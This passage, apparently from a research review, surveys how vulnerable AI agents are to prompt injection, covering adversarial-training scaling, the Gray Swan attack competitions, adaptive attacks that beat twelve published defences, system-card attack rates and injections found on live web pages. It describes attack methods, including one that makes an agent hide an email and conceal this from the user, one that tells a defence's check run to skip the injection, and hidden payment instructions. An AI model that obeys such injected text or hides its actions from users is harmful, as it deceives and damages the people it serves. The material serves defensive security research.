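An agent's context also grows as it works. In INFUSE, models that took more steps on harmless tasks were more vulnerable on average, with a correlation of about 0.5. But for any given model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack than shorter ones. Models that take more steps may also read more files and persist for longer, in which case shortening their runs wouldn't necessarily make them safer.

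### The same defensive training at different sizes

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in training as well as in size or ability. Howe and colleagues came closest to separating these factors by giving models of many sizes the same adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a collection, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this collection and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

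Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness. When training is held fixed, size alone doesn't reliably protect a model, but a larger model learns a defence from fewer examples. The larger models still needed more computation in total, because each round used more.

The larger models were also somewhat better at handling changes to the attack. The researchers trained the models on attacks added at the end of the text. When they moved the attack slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones lost more. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably robust. When the training attacks were only random tokens, small models gained more protection against the stronger search attack than large ones did.

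Two of the models in INFUSE allow a similar comparison for agents. Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model started out no safer and seemed to gain more from the training, which fits Howe and colleagues' result. However, the margins of error for the two trained models overlap, and the attackers used prewritten texts. Chen and colleagues had already shown that a search program could beat the same defence on the smaller model most of the time.

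Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation attackers needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender did more training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its computation, attackers needed less than twice as much to maintain that success rate. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much computation in training to double the amount an attack required.

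Larger models did start from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues. They based this projection on classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, facing attackers who could only add a few tokens to a text. Someone attacking an agent can write whole documents and choose which of the agent's tools to target.

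## Attack competitions and observations of deployed systems

Most experiments test a model against attacks by a few researchers or a search program. In a public competition, hundreds of people attack the same models for money, and they can build on attacks that have already worked. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run two large competitions for attacks on agents. Its partners included several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute.

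### The 2025 competition

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report that in one month almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models and had simulated tools. In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk that was allowed to discuss only the current patient's records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's.

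About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Zou and colleagues also divide successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives a rate of 12.7%. By that measure, attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect injections 27.1%. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 4.2% for chat attacks and 36.8% for indirect injections.

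The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Models broke their rules in 20–60% of the scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% with ten. This is a harsher test than ten ordinary attempts, because each attack had already worked on some model.

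The competition awarded prizes from a $171,800 pool for the most successes, the fastest and the first. These rewards encourage participants to look for new attacks on many targets. A criminal would settle for one old attack on one valuable target, so the competition is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which ones people will use.

### The 2026 competition

The second competition considered only indirect injection. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and, as a new requirement, leave no sign of this in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a list of urgent emails. An injection in a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. The user sees an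 ordinary list and misses the deadline.

The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a judge model scored the reply for concealment. Participants made 271,588 attempts and chose to submit 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues use the per-attempt rate to compare models.

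| Model | Attack success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. (The published results leave out a trial round with four scenarios.)

These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because they count only attempts that also passed the concealment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the test, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed, so its published rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

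The rates Dziemian and colleagues report aren't really an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection attempt, though the paper describes them as one. The conditions did favour the attackers, who saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom would. The organisers also had developers switch off any separate filters. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert with the same information would probably do better than the average.

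Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. None of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this asymmetry is unavoidable, as with Korgul and colleagues' web agents, because only 2.5% of the whole collection worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

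The replays also showed how much a single attempt depends on luck. Many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the organisers repeated them on that same model. An injection that fails once may therefore work unchanged the next time.

### Ability and model family

Both papers conclude that a model's family and training matter more for its security than its ability does. In the 2026 competition, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. More able models were slightly harder to attack, but a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about three times in ten.

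This result is also compatible with a strong relationship. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so ability could explain half of the variation between models or almost none of it. In a sample this small, a correlation would need to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant.

Zou and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for the 2025 competition. They call the negative correlation "non-negligible" but argue that it isn't consistent, because o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability and very different robustness. Any imperfect correlation has exceptions like this, so one pair of models is weak evidence against a trend.

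The evidence that model family matters is somewhat better. The three Claude models in the 2026 competition had attack success rates between 0.5% and 1.3%, while the range across all models was 0.5% to 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond but differ greatly in attack success. Part of that difference arises because Kimi K2 can't process images and so wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, compared with 8.9% when agents used only tools.

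Among the three Claude models and Amazon's two Nova models, the more capable models in each family were more robust, though both families would come out in that order by chance one time in twelve. Capability may help when training is similar, with differences in training between companies hiding the effect. The competitions can't test this because developers don't disclose enough about their training. Training a model specifically to ignore injections wasn't sufficient either. Meta-SecAlign was trained this way, and Dziemian and colleagues place the version that took part among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust.

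### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

The competitions mostly tested models without added defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack method for each defence and did not deliberately limit computing power. In one method, a model proposed injections, received feedback on how the target responded, and revised the most promising ones. In another, reinforcement learning also updated the attacking model's weights.

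| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Injection | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on attacks | Injection | 96% |
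| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Injection | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Injection | 95% |

Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the success rates had been as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% for Meta-SecAlign.

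The defence MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of the defence. Given a description, the model adapted by writing injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising. The second run then didn't repeat the injected call, and the success rate rose to 95%.

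A fixed test set overstates security because it measures the average over a list of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a defence blocks 99 of 100 known attacks. Its published attack success rate will be 1%, but someone who tries all 100 will find the exception and can keep using it. The listed attacks also predate the defence, and developers often train on them or similar ones.

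Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. The comparison favoured the participants, since a case counted as a success for them if any one of them succeeded. Still, it shows that resisting one search program is not enough to establish that a defence works.

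These failures support only limited conclusions. The attacks on filters used the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. The filters also stood in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the 2026 competition, so they might do better with a more robust one. All 12 defences try to recognise bad text or to make the model resist it, and none confines an agent as CaMeL or FIDES does. Their failure is therefore further evidence for the LangSec view of recognition but little evidence about confinement. A later defence of the same general kind, Chen and colleagues' SecPO, did much better against one of these searches.

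### Attack rates that developers publish

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested it. Some cards now include attack success rates for prompt injection. The figures below come from reports on these cards by VentureBeat, the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), and TechRepublic (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

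| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
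| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | Average over attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% |

The first two rows differ only in the number of attempts. Attacks still failed in about a fifth of the scenarios after 200 attempts, whereas an attacker with an independent 17.8% chance of success on each attempt would almost certainly succeed within 25. The model must therefore have been easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard in others. The two 200-attempt figures equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that Anthropic used only a small number of scenarios. If it used 14, the safeguards stopped the attacks in three more of them.

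The safeguards seem far more effective for Claude Opus 4.8, where they reduced the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic also turned off the model's extended reasoning, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments. Even if those environments were a random sample of what agents encounter, up to about 2% of all environments could be vulnerable. The result would also mean less if the attacker could adapt only to the model and not to the safeguards, because Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past every filter they tested.

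Developers choose their own tests and can change them, so figures from different cards may not be comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in coding in February 2026, but the card for Claude Fable 5 in June gave 2.09% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Either the newer model was easier to attack, or Anthropic had made the test harder. Results for the same model can also differ widely between tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt on ART, and still near zero after 100. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded 5.9% of the time. This gap may exist partly because the browser test involves different tasks, and partly because ART replays attacks that people wrote against older models.

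The ranking of even a single company's models depends on the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, however, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's earlier cards covered less. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against "known prompt injection attacks", and according to VentureBeat, it tested GPT-5.5 only against known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other applications. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to generate new direct attacks, which is a better test than a fixed list. But if a developer also trains a model against the attacker that later tests it, the result will mainly show how well the model resists that attacker.

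The models in the table now have successors. In September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Injections on real web pages

Competitions and system cards cover attacks that someone was paid to invent. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that people had already put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss injections.

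They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million sites. They found more injections through two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to 15,387. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of these. Most injections were invisible to human visitors, and about half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display.

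| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secret information | 13 |

An injection can have more than one aim. Most of these injections come from site owners who want to interfere with software that copies their pages. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Some job advertisements include an instruction that exposes applicants who use an AI system to apply. These count as injections, but many people would side with their authors. Only the 13 attempts to extract information resemble the data theft that competitions simulate.

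That number is probably too low. Criminals have good reason to avoid well-known phrases, and a malicious site can show an injection to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else. The search also missed injections in images, most of those in languages other than English, and those on pages that require a login. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

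To test whether the injections worked, they asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received every page in four forms, ranging from plain text to the server's complete response, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
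| Medium | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed-source | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Small models did worst, especially with plain text, where they followed 8.0% of the injections. Plain text lacks the formatting that shows a sentence was hidden from human readers. In six cases, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

Khodayari and colleagues warn that a low success rate doesn't always mean a model resisted. Complete responses were often too long for a model's context window, and 25.8% of those runs failed. But such failures can't explain most of the low rates. If the small models had followed 8% of the injections in their failed runs, their overall rate would have risen only from 4.2% to about 5.5%.

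The test may also understate the danger because an injection in an HTTP header never reaches a model that receives only a page's visible text. The success rate among injections that did reach the models could be higher. The models also had no tools. Following an instruction in a summary is easier than carrying out a theft, but an agent with tools has more ways to do damage.

### Attacks on agents in use

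Researchers have repeatedly shown that injections can work on commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by Johann Rehberger, who in 2024 used injections to extract personal information from Microsoft Copilot and to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and in 2025 attacked ChatGPT Operator and the coding agent Devin. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break AI agents within ten days in July 2026, with targets including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

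*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. A hidden payment instruction is good evidence that someone tried to steal money, but it doesn't establish that any agent paid.

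Confirmed losses are much harder to document than attempts, because someone whose agent has hidden an email or approved bad code may never connect the consequences with an injection. In the 2026 competition, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions left no sign in its reply. The agent's log would still show them, but few users read long lists of tool calls.

The companies that run agents can best measure the problem, because they can compare the actions in their logs with what users asked for. They would need to publish how many injections their agents encountered, how many led to an action, and how many of those actions caused a loss. These figures can't be derived from counts of attempts and demonstrations.
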